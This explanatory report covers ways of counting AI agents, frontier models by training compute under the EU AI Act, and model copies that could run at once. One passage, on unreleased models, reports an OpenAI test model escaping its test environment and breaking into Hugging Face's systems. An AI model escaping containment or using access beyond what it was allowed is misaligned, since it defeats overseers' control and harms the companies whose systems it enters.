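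## Counting AI agents from platform and tool records

A firm that says in a survey that it uses AI may be running one AI agent or ten thousand. Agents are harder to count than products or firms because almost anyone can start one without telling anybody. For example, someone might ask an agent to compare car insurance quotes, and it might finish in nine minutes. No government inventory would list that agent, and a survey the next month would show only that the person uses AI.

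The agent does leave some traces. The company running the model logs the agent's requests, each insurer's website logs a visit, and any service the agent signed in to has an account for it. Outsiders can't see the model company's logs, so they mostly count agents using accounts, downloads of the tools that agents use, and web traffic.

### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, intended it for AI agents, with humans allowed only to read. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model act through its owner's computer and messaging apps. By 1 February the site reported over 1.5 million registered agents. Elon Musk called the launch the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI could surpass human intelligence.

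The security firm Wiz then discovered that anyone could read Moltbook's entire database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million accounts had about 17,000 human owners:

1,500,000 / 17,000 ≈ 88 accounts per owner

That average is misleading because a Wiz researcher, Gal Nagli, had registered a large share of the accounts himself. Reports differ on how many. eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* cites a post in which he put the number at 500,000. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports him saying that he had his agent register 1 million. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) reports only that he could register a million in minutes. Wiz's own report doesn't state how many he registered, but it says that anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop because the site didn't limit the rate of registrations.

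If all his accounts were in the 1.5 million, the average for everyone else was much lower:

- If he registered 500,000: 1,000,000 / 17,000 ≈ 59 accounts per owner
- If he registered 1 million: 500,000 / 17,000 ≈ 29 accounts per owner

So between a third and two thirds of the reported population may have come from one person testing the site.

Most accounts also had no visible activity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that 22,020 accounts had posted or commented by about 5 February, which is 1.5% of the registered total and about 1.3 active accounts per owner. The number of agents could be higher, since an agent might read the site without posting. It could also be lower, because Wiz found that a human could post as an "agent" with a basic web request and that the site had no way to check.

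| Counting rule | Total | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | 1.5 million | 1 February |
| Human owners | About 17,000 | About 1 February |
| Accounts that had posted or commented | 22,020 | About 5 February |
| Accounts confirmed to be AI agents | Unknown | – |

The number of accounts that had posted rose quickly at first. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found 38,830 by 8 February, and a revised version of Li's paper found 55,932 that had posted or commented by 10 February. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) put the total at 175,036 by 29 March, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found 184,909 by 6 October. The last two totals imply that only about 52 new accounts a day became active over those six months.

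These totals are cumulative, so they don't show the site's decline. De Marzo and colleagues found that weekly active accounts peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90%. They also describe their 184,909 accounts as about 12% of those registered, but they divide an October total by a registration figure from early February. In March the site claimed 2.8 million agents, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta just snapped up Moltbook, the ‘Reddit for AI’*. Dividing by that figure gives a share below 7%.

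### Using timing to look for agents

Li tried to estimate how many of the active accounts were acting on their own. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, which on Moltbook meant every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. A human who keeps telling an agent to post should disrupt the pattern. Li measured how regular the posts were with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap.

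Suppose one account's gaps are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, and another's are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours. Both average 4 hours, but the standard deviations are about 0.7 and 5.8:

first account: 0.7 / 4 ≈ 0.18

second account: 5.8 / 4 ≈ 1.45

Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% (1,510) fell in the autonomous group, 54.8% in the human-influenced group, and the rest in between.

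The 1,510 figure can't be used to fill the empty row in the table. A simple script with no AI in it can post every four hours, so regular timing is evidence of a schedule rather than of an agent. An agent could also post irregularly because it only sometimes found a discussion worth joining. Li had no accounts whose true status was known to check the method against, and 82% of the active accounts had posted too rarely to classify. The result also depends on the method used. The first version of the paper, which used a shorter period and required only three posts, reported an autonomous share of 26.5%.

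Li's main check used a shutdown of about 44 hours, after which the site made every agent sign in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that irregular accounts had more attentive owners. But every account needed its owner's help to return, so the check can't show who chose the words in any particular post.

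### Products, tools and deployed systems

Researchers have also tried counting the products that people use as agents, the tools that agents call, and the systems that organisations have built.

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) selected 30 of 95 candidate products for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, with a cut-off date of 31 December 2025. Each product had to meet four tests of agency: it could do most of a task independently, pursue a complex goal, change things outside the conversation, and adapt to new tasks. It also needed some sign of importance, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. It had to be publicly available, usable without programming skill, and suitable for general tasks.

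The previous edition listed 67 systems. The count fell to 30 because the researchers tightened the rules to study fewer products in more depth, so the drop doesn't show that agents became rarer. For example, the new rules exclude agents that only write code, and nearly three quarters of the earlier 67 specialised in software engineering or computer use. A separate website with looser standards lists over 600 agents.

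The index is good evidence about what the main products have in common. Nearly all of them rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a fault in one family could affect many products at once. However, the index can't show how many agents are running. Thirteen of the 30 products are business platforms, many of which let customers build their own agents. Each platform is one entry, however many agents its customers have built.

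Tools give a more detailed record. Many developers now package them as "servers" that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to files, websites and other software. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) started with 73,338 possible servers from two public sites and removed duplicates, unrelated code and servers without clearly described tools. This left 19,388 servers containing 177,436 tools, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

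The number of public tools rose about 36-fold from January 2025 to February 2026, while monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million. The download figures cover only 3,854 of the servers, but they are useful for tracking what people want agents to do. Tools that take actions, such as editing a file or sending a payment, rose from 27% of downloads to 65% over the whole period. Most of the rest only read information. Stein used a language model to sort the tools, and human checkers agreed with it 81% of the time on whether a tool takes actions.

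The number of agents can't be calculated from counts of tools or downloads. A developer who starts 40 agents a day, each on a fresh virtual machine, and installs three servers each time adds 120 downloads a day. Another developer who starts just as many agents but reuses one machine, having downloaded the three servers last year, adds nothing to this month's downloads. Stein's data also miss private tools and tools that run on someone else's computer, which an agent can call without downloading anything.

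Listings can also remain in a registry after the enthusiasm that produced them fades. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) studied the public registry of OpenClaw "skills", which are written instructions for particular jobs. The number of skills nearly doubled in 91 days, and most of those visible in June 2026 were created in two months. By the end of the study, monthly additions were falling.

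The most direct evidence about agents inside organisations comes from the people who build them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. It based its main results on the interviews and on 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use.

Of the deployed systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and just over half mainly served an organisation's own employees. Many of these agents would never appear on a site like Moltbook. 43% of the systems had hundreds of users, while 26% had between tens of thousands and more than a million a day. Because usage varied this much, counting each system once would badly distort any estimate of activity.

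The survey's ratio of 86 to 306 (28%) isn't a reliable estimate of the share of agent projects that reach deployment, because the respondents weren't a random sample of developers. The researchers recruited them through professional networks, social media, an online course and events about agents. Respondents could also skip questions, so some percentages describe only 50 to 70 systems. Pan and colleagues say that their results aren't fixed estimates of prevalence.

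### Reachable servers and web traffic

Another approach is to scan the internet for computers that respond like a known agent program. *ASTELD* (2026), a proposed scheme for classifying agents, cites reports that scans in late March 2026 found about 500,000 OpenClaw "instances" open to the internet. Each instance is an installation of the software, not a running copy of a model, and might be handling several tasks or none.

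The scan also misses well-protected copies of OpenClaw. OpenClaw is designed to run privately on its owner's device, so a scan mostly finds copies that somebody has exposed, by mistake or on purpose. The 500,000 figure is therefore a better measure of security risk than of how many people use OpenClaw. Attackers could reportedly take over more than 15,000 of those installations by known methods.

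Counting agents by their visits to websites has the opposite problem, because many agents look like people. In *FP-Agent*, Wang (2026) had seven AI browsing agents and a group of humans book flights, shop and use a forum on a test website. Bot detection from Cloudflare, a web security company, caught only one of the seven. Wang's own classifier caught all seven, largely from the way they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. But Wang had trained it on those same seven agents, so it might do worse with unfamiliar ones.

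Cloudflare caught one in seven agent products, but that product's share of agent traffic could be much larger or smaller than one seventh. A count based on Cloudflare's detection would be nearly complete if the product made 90% of all agent visits, but would miss almost everything if it made 1%. Even a perfect detector would count visits rather than agents. The insurance agent made twelve visits, so adding up the insurers' logs would count it twelve times.

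### Forecasts of billions of agents

Industry forecasts of "billions of agents" mean little without a unit. Suppose 100 million people each give an agent ten tasks a day, and each task takes three minutes. (These figures are illustrative.) If every task starts a new agent, a billion agents start work every day. Little's law, introduced in the first section, gives the number working at an average moment:

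1,000,000,000 × 3 / 1,440 minutes in a day ≈ 2.1 million

The same activity could count as a billion agents a day, 100 million personal agents or 2.1 million agents at work. If everyone used the same product, that product would add one entry to the AI Agent Index. A forecaster who counted each chatbot account with access to tools as an agent could say the total had already passed a billion, because ChatGPT alone has over 1.2 billion weekly users.

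Registered accounts are a worse unit for such a forecast than tasks completed or agents running at once. If one researcher can create a million accounts in minutes, he could create a billion in a few days at the same speed without any more work getting done. Counts of tasks or running agents are harder to inflate because both use computing power that somebody has to pay for.

### What identifiers would make countable

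Researchers have proposed giving AI agents IDs, partly because websites can't easily tell agents from people. These IDs would make it possible to count whichever unit they identify.

Staufer and colleagues found that 7 of the 30 products they examined publish stable labels and network addresses that websites can use to recognise them, while 6 present themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from. A website can therefore count ChatGPT Agent's requests reliably, but it can't tell how many agents sent them, because a thousand signed requests could come from one agent or from hundreds.

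An ID could instead connect an agent to its owner. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, and TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'* quotes an internal post in which a Meta executive valued Moltbook's registry of agents "verified and tethered to human owners". Owners could then be counted, as long as nobody could register under several names, but the registry wouldn't show that an account holder was an AI. Tom's Guide reported that Moltbook claimed 2.8 million agents in March, of which owners had verified just under 200,000 through their X accounts. This verification confirms that somebody claimed the account, but the account can still be running a simple script.

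Counting agents at work would require a separate ID for each task, with a start and end time. Websites could then combine their records without counting any agent twice. If a hotel site records 600 IDs in a day and an airline site records 500, with 200 on both lists, there were 900 different agents across the two sites.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many agents were active in total, including those that visited neither site. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations from two catches. The airline saw 200 of the hotel site's 600 agents, or one in three. If it also saw one in three of all agents, its 500 visitors imply a total of 1,500:

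600 × 500 / 200 = 1,500

This estimate is probably too low, because an agent booking a hotel is more likely than other agents to also book a flight. Sharing the records would also reveal much about what people use their agents for, so a public count might have to rely on totals compiled by a trusted third party.

Any such count would cover only agents that carry an ID. Someone running a downloaded model could leave the ID out, and people using agents for fraud would have a reason to. Websites could refuse agents without IDs, but they would first have to recognise them as agents, and Cloudflare's detection recognised only one of Wang's seven agents.

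## Counting the most advanced models by training compute

A count of agents or products gives a simple menu bot the same weight as the best model in the world. Anyone who wants to know how common advanced AI is must first identify the strongest models, usually by training compute, which is the total FLOP used to train them.

### Why training compute, and why 10²⁵

Capability would be a better criterion, but it is hard to reduce to one number, and tests go out of date as models improve. Training compute is a single number that tends to rise with capability, and developers know it early. According to recital 112 of the EU's AI Act, they have to allocate computing power in advance, so they can tell that a model will cross a compute threshold before they have finished training it, when its final capabilities can't yet be tested.

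In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend such thresholds as a first filter but call compute an imperfect proxy for risk. Some models trained with a lot of compute may be harmless, and some trained with little could be dangerous.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and therefore that it poses "systemic risk", meaning that its reach or its failures could do damage across the EU market. According to Recital 111, systemic risks come from particularly high capabilities, and compute is one of the available approximations for capability. The threshold was a way to pick out the leading models of the time, and it doesn't mark a sudden change in what models can do. In late 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* put the cost of training a model above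 the threshold at tens of millions of euros and noted that only a handful of companies made such models.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption by arguing that the model isn't among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

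### Estimating what developers don't disclose

Many developers keep their training compute private, but outsiders can often work it out from other facts. If they know the model's size and how much text it learned from, they can use a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. For an illustrative model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

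If they know the hardware instead, they multiply the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the fraction of that speed achieved in practice, and the training time. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Ten thousand of them running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of top speed would perform:

10,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

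When neither set of facts is public, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. It fits a curve relating compute to score on each test, using models whose compute is known, and then finds the compute that matches the new model's score. To check the method, Epoch left out each known model in turn and estimated its compute from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish a huge model from a small one, but not to determine whether a model near a threshold is above or below it. For example, Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below the EU's threshold, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

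Epoch's latest list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP has 33 entries, but only nine have high-precision compute estimates. Another eight have no numerical estimate, and Epoch included them because of how well they performed and how much hardware their developers had. Epoch also names 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out.

Estimating training compute is harder for regulators, because a company might misstate a training run or not declare it. The EU's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* covers size-based and hardware-based estimation methods and treats checking declared and undeclared runs as a separate challenge.

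### Kumar and Manning's forecast, step by step

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed various training compute thresholds by the end of 2028. The forecast is based on 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch's dataset of "notable" models. A model can qualify as notable by, for example, having over a million monthly users or achieving a record test score.

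They begin with all the compute that goes into AI work of any kind. Training compute in the dataset had grown 6.3-fold a year, while a separate forecast, based on chip production and spending, had total AI compute growing 3.4-fold. They trusted the second figure more and gave it three times the weight:

0.25 × 6.3 + 0.75 × 3.4 ≈ 4.1

Compute grows about 280-fold in four years at a rate of 4.1-fold a year. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice of weights is subjective, but it doesn't affect the result much. Equal weights raise their central estimate for models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028 from 165 to 195.

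The next step is to estimate the share of compute used to train models for release. The estimate is 40% in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to research experiments and running models for users.

They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In past years, each tenfold band of model size received roughly ten times as much total compute as the band below it. So models within a factor of ten of the year's largest get about 90% of the compute, the next band down gets about 9%, and the one below that about 0.9%.

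To turn these percentages into numbers of models, they work out the size of the largest model from its share of the year's training compute. GPT-3 took 46% in 2020, and the largest model of 2024 took about 10%. For future years, they let the share vary between 5% and 50%.

Suppose developers spend 10²⁷ FLOP on training in a year and the largest model takes 10% of it, or 10²⁶. A typical model in each band is the geometric mean of the band's two ends. (These are illustrative figures, simpler than the ones in the paper.)

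| Model size (FLOP) | Share of compute | Compute for the band | Typical model | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | 90% | 9 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 28 |
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | 9% | 9 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 28 |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | 0.9% | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²³ | 28 |

That year adds 28 models above the EU's threshold. If the largest model had used half of the compute, a typical model in the top band would be five times as big, and the same 90% of compute would be enough to train only about six of them. If the largest model had used 5%, it would be enough to train 57. The largest model's share therefore measures how concentrated the industry is, and Kumar and Manning expect concentration to fall as more companies train very large models.

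For their actual forecast, they drew models at random from each band until the compute ran out, then counted those above the threshold. They repeated this 1,000 times with different growth rates, shares and divisions between bands. The ranges below contain the middle 90% of the results.

| What Kumar and Manning count | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models so far above 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
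| All models so far above 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| That year's models within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

(The 10²⁶ line comes from an export-control framework that the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025.)

When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020–2023, every actual count fell within the predicted range. They regard this as considerable evidence for the forecast, but the test was rather easy because they had fitted the method to data that included those years.

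The ranges also leave out one large source of error. Small models are less likely to qualify as notable, and by 2028 a model of 10²⁵ FLOP will be small. When Kumar and Manning allowed for this by assigning much more of the compute to smaller models, their central estimate for 2028 rose to 359, above the 306 at the top of their main range. The lower end of that range, 103, therefore seems more reliable than the upper end.

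### Fixed lines and moving lines

The first two rows of the forecast climb every year while the third hardly changes. To see why, suppose that in the illustrative example training compute grows tenfold the following year, to 10²⁸ FLOP, and the largest model again uses 10% of it. Every band moves up by a factor of ten. There are still 28 models within a factor of ten of the largest, but they now lie between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The 28 in the band below lie between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, so they are also above the EU's fixed line. In total, 56 new models exceed that line, twice as many as the year before, and a year later 84 would.

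In the moving count, total compute cancels out:

models within a factor of ten = (0.9 × total) / (share × total / √10) ≈ 2.8 / share

A share of 16%, near the middle of Kumar and Manning's range on a logarithmic scale, gives about 18 models a year, not far from the 14–16 in their simulations. The number would change much only if developers changed how they divide compute between models.

The fixed line shows how many models have reached the scale of 2023's leading models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The moving line shows how many competitors are close to the largest models. It is nearly useless as a measure of how common advanced AI is, because it would give about 15 models a year even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, or if all of those models and hundreds of smaller ones came to outperform skilled people.

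A fixed compute threshold works better, but only if someone has shown that models above it have the abilities in question. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is probably at least as capable as GPT-4 was, but GPT-4 fell well short of matching skilled people across most cognitive work. The 165 models forecast for 2028 include any that their developers will have withdrawn by then.

A moving threshold gives a regulator a steady workload, but a developer can't know where the threshold will be when its own model is ready, because that depends on what its rivals train. Epoch AI uses both fixed and moving thresholds in its database. It calls a model "large-scale" if its training compute is above 10²³ FLOP, and "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute at release.

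### Forecasts and actual counts

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the size of the largest training run rather than from total compute. It projects that size from investment, chip prices and training time, which together imply 4.6-fold growth a year. It then assumes that other models' training compute will be distributed below the largest run as it has been historically. The projected count is about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The 2027 figure falls to about 10 if investment stalls and rises to about 80 if investment booms and spreads to more developers.

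Kumar and Manning's central estimate for almost the same date is 24. The agreement suggests that the arithmetic is right, but both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch's data, so neither independently confirms the other.

Epoch's list of 33 models ends in mid-2025, well before the date of the forecast. Only two of the models have estimates above 10²⁶. Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is at 1.5 × 10²⁶. The second estimate is speculative, and Epoch's range for it extends down to 5 × 10²⁵, so only Grok-3 is firmly above the threshold. To reach 30 by January 2027, developers would have had to release about three such models every two months since mid-2025. They may have done so, but the list doesn't cover that period.

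In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months. That fits Kumar and Manning's central forecast that 32 models will cross it during 2026.

The EU should have the best count, because Article 52 of the AI Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, but as of early December 2026, neither a list nor an official number of notified models appears to be public.

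The nearest available figure is a count of companies. In August 2026 the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers of general-purpose models, according to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, but the Commission didn't publish the full list of recipients. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Some of the recipients presumably have no model above the threshold, and others have several.

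An official list would differ from Epoch's because it would cover only models on the EU market and leave out those whose developers had successfully argued against the presumption. Companies also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, so a list published today could lack many of Epoch's 33. Kumar and Manning weren't sure that the law would cover video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, but the Commission's later guidance generally includes them.

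### Efficiency gains

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Epoch cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. Three years after a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP, an equally capable one would need:

- with slow gains: 10²⁵ / 1.8³ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- with fast gains: 10²⁵ / 5.3³ ≈ 6.7 × 10²² FLOP

Either model would fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A count of models above that threshold therefore leaves out a growing number whose abilities would have counted as advanced when legislators set it.

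In Europe, however, the pressure is to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted this to spare local companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The disagreement is about the threshold's purpose. If a certain level of ability is dangerous however many models have it, efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, but if the aim is to supervise whichever models are currently the strongest, the threshold should rise with them. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising it. The Commission can also designate smaller models, which partly addresses the concern about dangerous abilities. By April 2026 the Commission hadn't committed to a change.

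### Compute spent when answering

Since 2024, developers have also improved results by letting models work longer on each answer. The same model may solve a hard problem when given ten minutes but not when given ten seconds, and its training compute doesn't reflect this difference. Test scores also become a worse guide to training compute, so Epoch doesn't use them to estimate it for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1.

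This is a good reason not to treat training compute as a full measure of ability. It matters less for the count, because both copies have the same weights and count as one model whatever their owners spend on running them. Kumar and Manning's forecasts also aren't very sensitive to how compute is split between training and answering, even though compute used for one can't be used for the other. When they raised the share for training in 2028 from 30% to 70%, with similarly high shares in earlier years, the central estimate rose only from 165 to 221.

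### Models derived from other models

A developer can train one large model and release many versions of it. Epoch tries to count training runs, so it counts DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, as one. This is hard when companies don't disclose which model they built on. Epoch's list has separate entries for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, although Epoch thinks the last two were probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, one training run accounts for three of the 33 entries.

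Under the EU's guidance, anyone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider in their own right only if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 10²⁵, so the thousands of companies that adapt models for their own customers will hardly ever add to the count. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, adds retraining to a model's cumulative total, according to Huxiu. A model that took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then pass the 10²⁶ threshold if its developer retrained it with another 3 × 10²⁵.

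### Unreleased models

Epoch can count only models that the public knows about. It expects that the largest ones will generally become known, though sometimes months after training. The AI Act has a similar gap, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping that aren't yet on the market. The Commission's guidance narrows the gap by including models that a company uses internally for processes essential to a product or service it sells. The duty to notify in advance also helps, but only with models headed for the market.

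An incident in the summer of 2026 showed that the remaining gap matters. A model that OpenAI was testing got out of its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Huxiu notes that it is unclear whether the EU's duties applied to the model, because OpenAI hadn't intended to release it. The model could have been trained with far more than 10²⁵ FLOP and still have been missing from both Epoch's list and the EU's. Any count of released models is therefore a lower bound, and it probably leaves out some of the newest and strongest models, because companies finish training a model before they sell it.

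## Estimating how many copies could run at once

A count of models doesn't show how much work they can do, because a company can run many copies of the same model at once. Computing power sets the limit:

copies that could run at once = available compute / compute that each copy needs

The number of copies that could run at once is the available compute divided by the compute each copy needs, both measured in FLOP per second. A copy here means one instance of a model working on one task. People disagree widely about both inputs. Available compute could mean the chips that trained the model, all the chips one company uses, or every AI chip in the world. The compute each copy needs depends on the size of the model and how fast the copy has to work.

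### GPT-4 on the chips that trained it

Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that has finished training could use the same chips to run many copies at once. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the researcher Tom Davidson estimated how many copies of GPT-4 could run this way.

He took GPT-4's training compute as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and assumed that training lasted four months, or about 10⁷ seconds:

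(3 × 10²⁵) / 10⁷ = 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size, so he assumed that it followed the "Chinchilla" rule, which recommends training on about 20 tokens for each parameter. At six operations per parameter per token, the training compute for a model with N parameters is:

6 × N × 20N = 3 × 10²⁵, which gives N ≈ 5 × 10¹¹

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, which comes to 10¹² FLOP here. If each copy works at ten tokens a second:

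(3 × 10¹⁸) / 10¹² = 3 million tokens per second

3 million / 10 = 300,000 copies

Some accounts of Davidson's calculation start from 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is closer to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. With his other inputs, that gives only about 200,000 copies.

The chips wouldn't have enough memory for 300,000 separate sets of weights, so many copies would share each set. These copies of GPT-4 also wouldn't equal 300,000 experts. Davidson makes that comparison only for a future AI that does as much useful thinking in one forward pass as a human expert does in a tenth of a second, so that ten tokens a second would match one expert.

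He also extrapolated to later models by assuming that GPT-5 would have ten times GPT-4's parameters and ten times its training data. Training it in the same time would take 100 times as much computing power, but running it would take only ten times as much per token, so the number of copies would rise tenfold to 3 million. Another step of the same size would give 30 million copies of GPT-6.

Models haven't grown as much as Davidson assumed. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses between 50 billion and 300 billion parameters for each token, fewer than the 500 billion that Davidson's method gives for GPT-4. A GPT-5 token therefore requires 1 × 10¹¹ to 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP, or 17 to 100 times less than he assumed. On its own, this difference would allow many more copies to run at once.

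### Epoch AI's estimate of digital workers

In October 2025 Epoch AI tried to work out how many "digital workers" OpenAI's hardware could supply. A digital worker is the amount of AI activity judged equal to one person's working day, counting only tasks that AI can do. (Whether AI could take over a whole job is a different matter.)

The first step was to estimate how many tokens GPT-5 generated each day, which Epoch did in two ways. One started from the hardware. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100 chips and used 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models for users. Epoch assumed that they achieved between 5% and 30% of their top speed, which gave roughly 10²⁵ FLOP a day:

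10²⁵ / (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 17 trillion tokens a day

10²⁵ / (1 × 10¹¹) = 100 trillion tokens a day

Epoch's other estimate started from usage. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day. At an assumed 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion tokens, and Epoch added a quarter of that, 4 trillion, for the API to get 20 trillion. The addition may be too small, since OpenAI reported that its API processed 6 billion tokens a minute that month, or 8.6 trillion a day. Epoch combined the two approaches and their uncertainties into a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day.

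It then needed a human equivalent. People think at about 380 words a minute, and a token is about three quarters of a word, so over an eight-hour day:

380 × 60 × 8 / 0.75 ≈ 240,000 tokens

19 trillion / 240,000 ≈ 80 million digital workers

This treats a token from GPT-5 as worth the same as a token of human thought. To avoid relying on that, Epoch also looked at software tasks that METR, a research group that tests AI's abilities, had timed people doing. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Matching an eight-hour day would therefore take 800,000 to 8 million tokens:

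19 trillion / 8 million ≈ 2.4 million digital workers

19 trillion / 800,000 ≈ 24 million digital workers

Epoch's combined median is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff. The median is close to the middle of the task-based range, so it mostly reflects how GPT-5 handled software problems. Other kinds of work could give a very different figure. Epoch notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person would need.

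A digital worker also differs from a running copy. A total of 19 trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second. If each instance produced 100 tokens a second (an illustrative speed), an average of 2.2 million instances would be running at once. Each would produce 8.6 million tokens in 24 hours, which equals 36 human days when converted at the speed of human thought, but only 1 to 11 human days when converted using METR's tasks.

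### Comparing chips with brains

An older method divides computing power by an estimate of what a human brain does, often 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. For OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day, this gives:

10²⁵ / (10¹⁵ × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 116,000

Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 workers and describes it as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate. The figures don't support that ratio, because 7 million is 70 times 100,000 and 80 million is 800 times as large.

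Even a ratio of 70 overstates the disagreement, because the calculation assumes brains run around the clock, while Epoch's workers work eight hours a day. At eight hours a day, the same compute supports about 350,000 brains, and 7 million is 20 times that number.

Most of the remaining gap arises because the brain method counts everything the brain does, including seeing, moving and regulating the body, while the token method counts only words. The 10¹⁵ FLOP that the brain method assigns to one second of brain activity could generate between 1,700 and 10,000 GPT-5 tokens, whereas a person thinks about eight tokens' worth of words in that time. Shiller suggests that the parts of the brain involved in thinking might account for only 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. That would raise the eight-hour figure to 3.5 million, half of Epoch's median. The two methods therefore don't contradict each other, though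 nobody knows the brain's figure to within a factor of ten.

### A new calculation for the end of 2026

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The total a year earlier was 386,000.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts its estimate of OpenAI's computing capacity from electrical power, because OpenAI disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts, so if OpenAI used only H100s, it would have had 1.3 million. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s, so a fleet of only GB200s would equal 2.3 million H100s. Epoch assumed a mixture based on Nvidia's sales. It checked its result with a separate estimate based on OpenAI's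 reported spending on cloud computing, which gave 1.64 million.

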